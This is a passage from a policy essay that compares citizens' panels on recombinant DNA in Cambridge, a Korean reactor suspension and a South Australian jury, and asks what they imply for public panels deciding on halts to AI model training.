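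Whether a panel is asked about stopping a technology probably depends largely on its sponsor. Officials in Cambridge and South Korea asked citizens because they had already halted work and needed to know what to do next. A company that sells chatbots has little reason to ask whether it should train the next one. A government that wanted an answer could copy the Korean design and have panel members choose between two specific options at the end.

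### How much carries over to a halt on training

The Cambridge and Korean panels suggest that frightened citizens will not always vote to stop a technology. Both could have made a temporary halt permanent, but chose to resume. The South Australian jury refused a project that had not begun. None of the three stopped work that a government wanted to continue, so they are better evidence about citizens reviewing or lifting a halt than about citizens ordering one.

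The panels also show that lay people can follow a technical argument well enough to make a sensible choice, at least when the choice is clear and both sides have time to make their case. The Cambridge board is the best example because it had to decide on detailed safety rules. But its members spent about 100 hours on the task, and few employers would allow that unless the law required it.

In early 1981 the Genetics Institute, a new biotechnology company, wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge, and about 200 residents came to a public meeting about it. One of the company's founders said he would swallow anything made there. According to Scheffler, such assurances did not persuade the crowd, and the city was unwilling to grant a permit. The company gave up on the site. Cambridge, by contrast, had given a few people months to study the subject. The comparison is rough,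 since the Somerville project was commercial and the city had no rules for recombinant DNA, which could also explain the result.

All three governments eventually did roughly what their panels advised. That is weak evidence that governments usually listen, since a report that a minister shelved would attract less attention. South Australia's government was also slow to respond to its panel's unwelcome verdict.

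Time is a bigger problem for a citizens' panel on AI training. The Cambridge moratorium lasted about seven months and the Korean reactor suspension three, and in both cases the technology under review hardly changed while citizens studied it. An AI company could train a new model in that time, and OpenAI's September 2026 pause lasted only 11 days.

The three panels also dealt mostly with evidence that their organisers could share. The NIH guidelines were public, and the Cambridge board could ask for laboratory plans. Citizens reviewing an AI model's hacking ability might need secret evidence, and none of these cases shows how a lay panel would handle such evidence.

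The rules also applied only within Cambridge. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of the biotechnology company Biogen, feared that the city's regulations would delay his work. According to Scheffler, he carried out important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British laboratory for research on biological warfare. The board had no way to prevent this and no duty to ask whether British residents accepted the risk.

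Strict rules don't always drive an industry away. In 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory despite the city's stricter rules. One of its executives explained that the battle over regulation there was over, while neighbouring towns were still uncertain. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance helped keep the industry there. But Biogen's scientists also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and the rules let them work. A halt would not let an AI developer work, so it would lack that reason to stay, and it might be able to rent computers in a country that had not agreed to stop.
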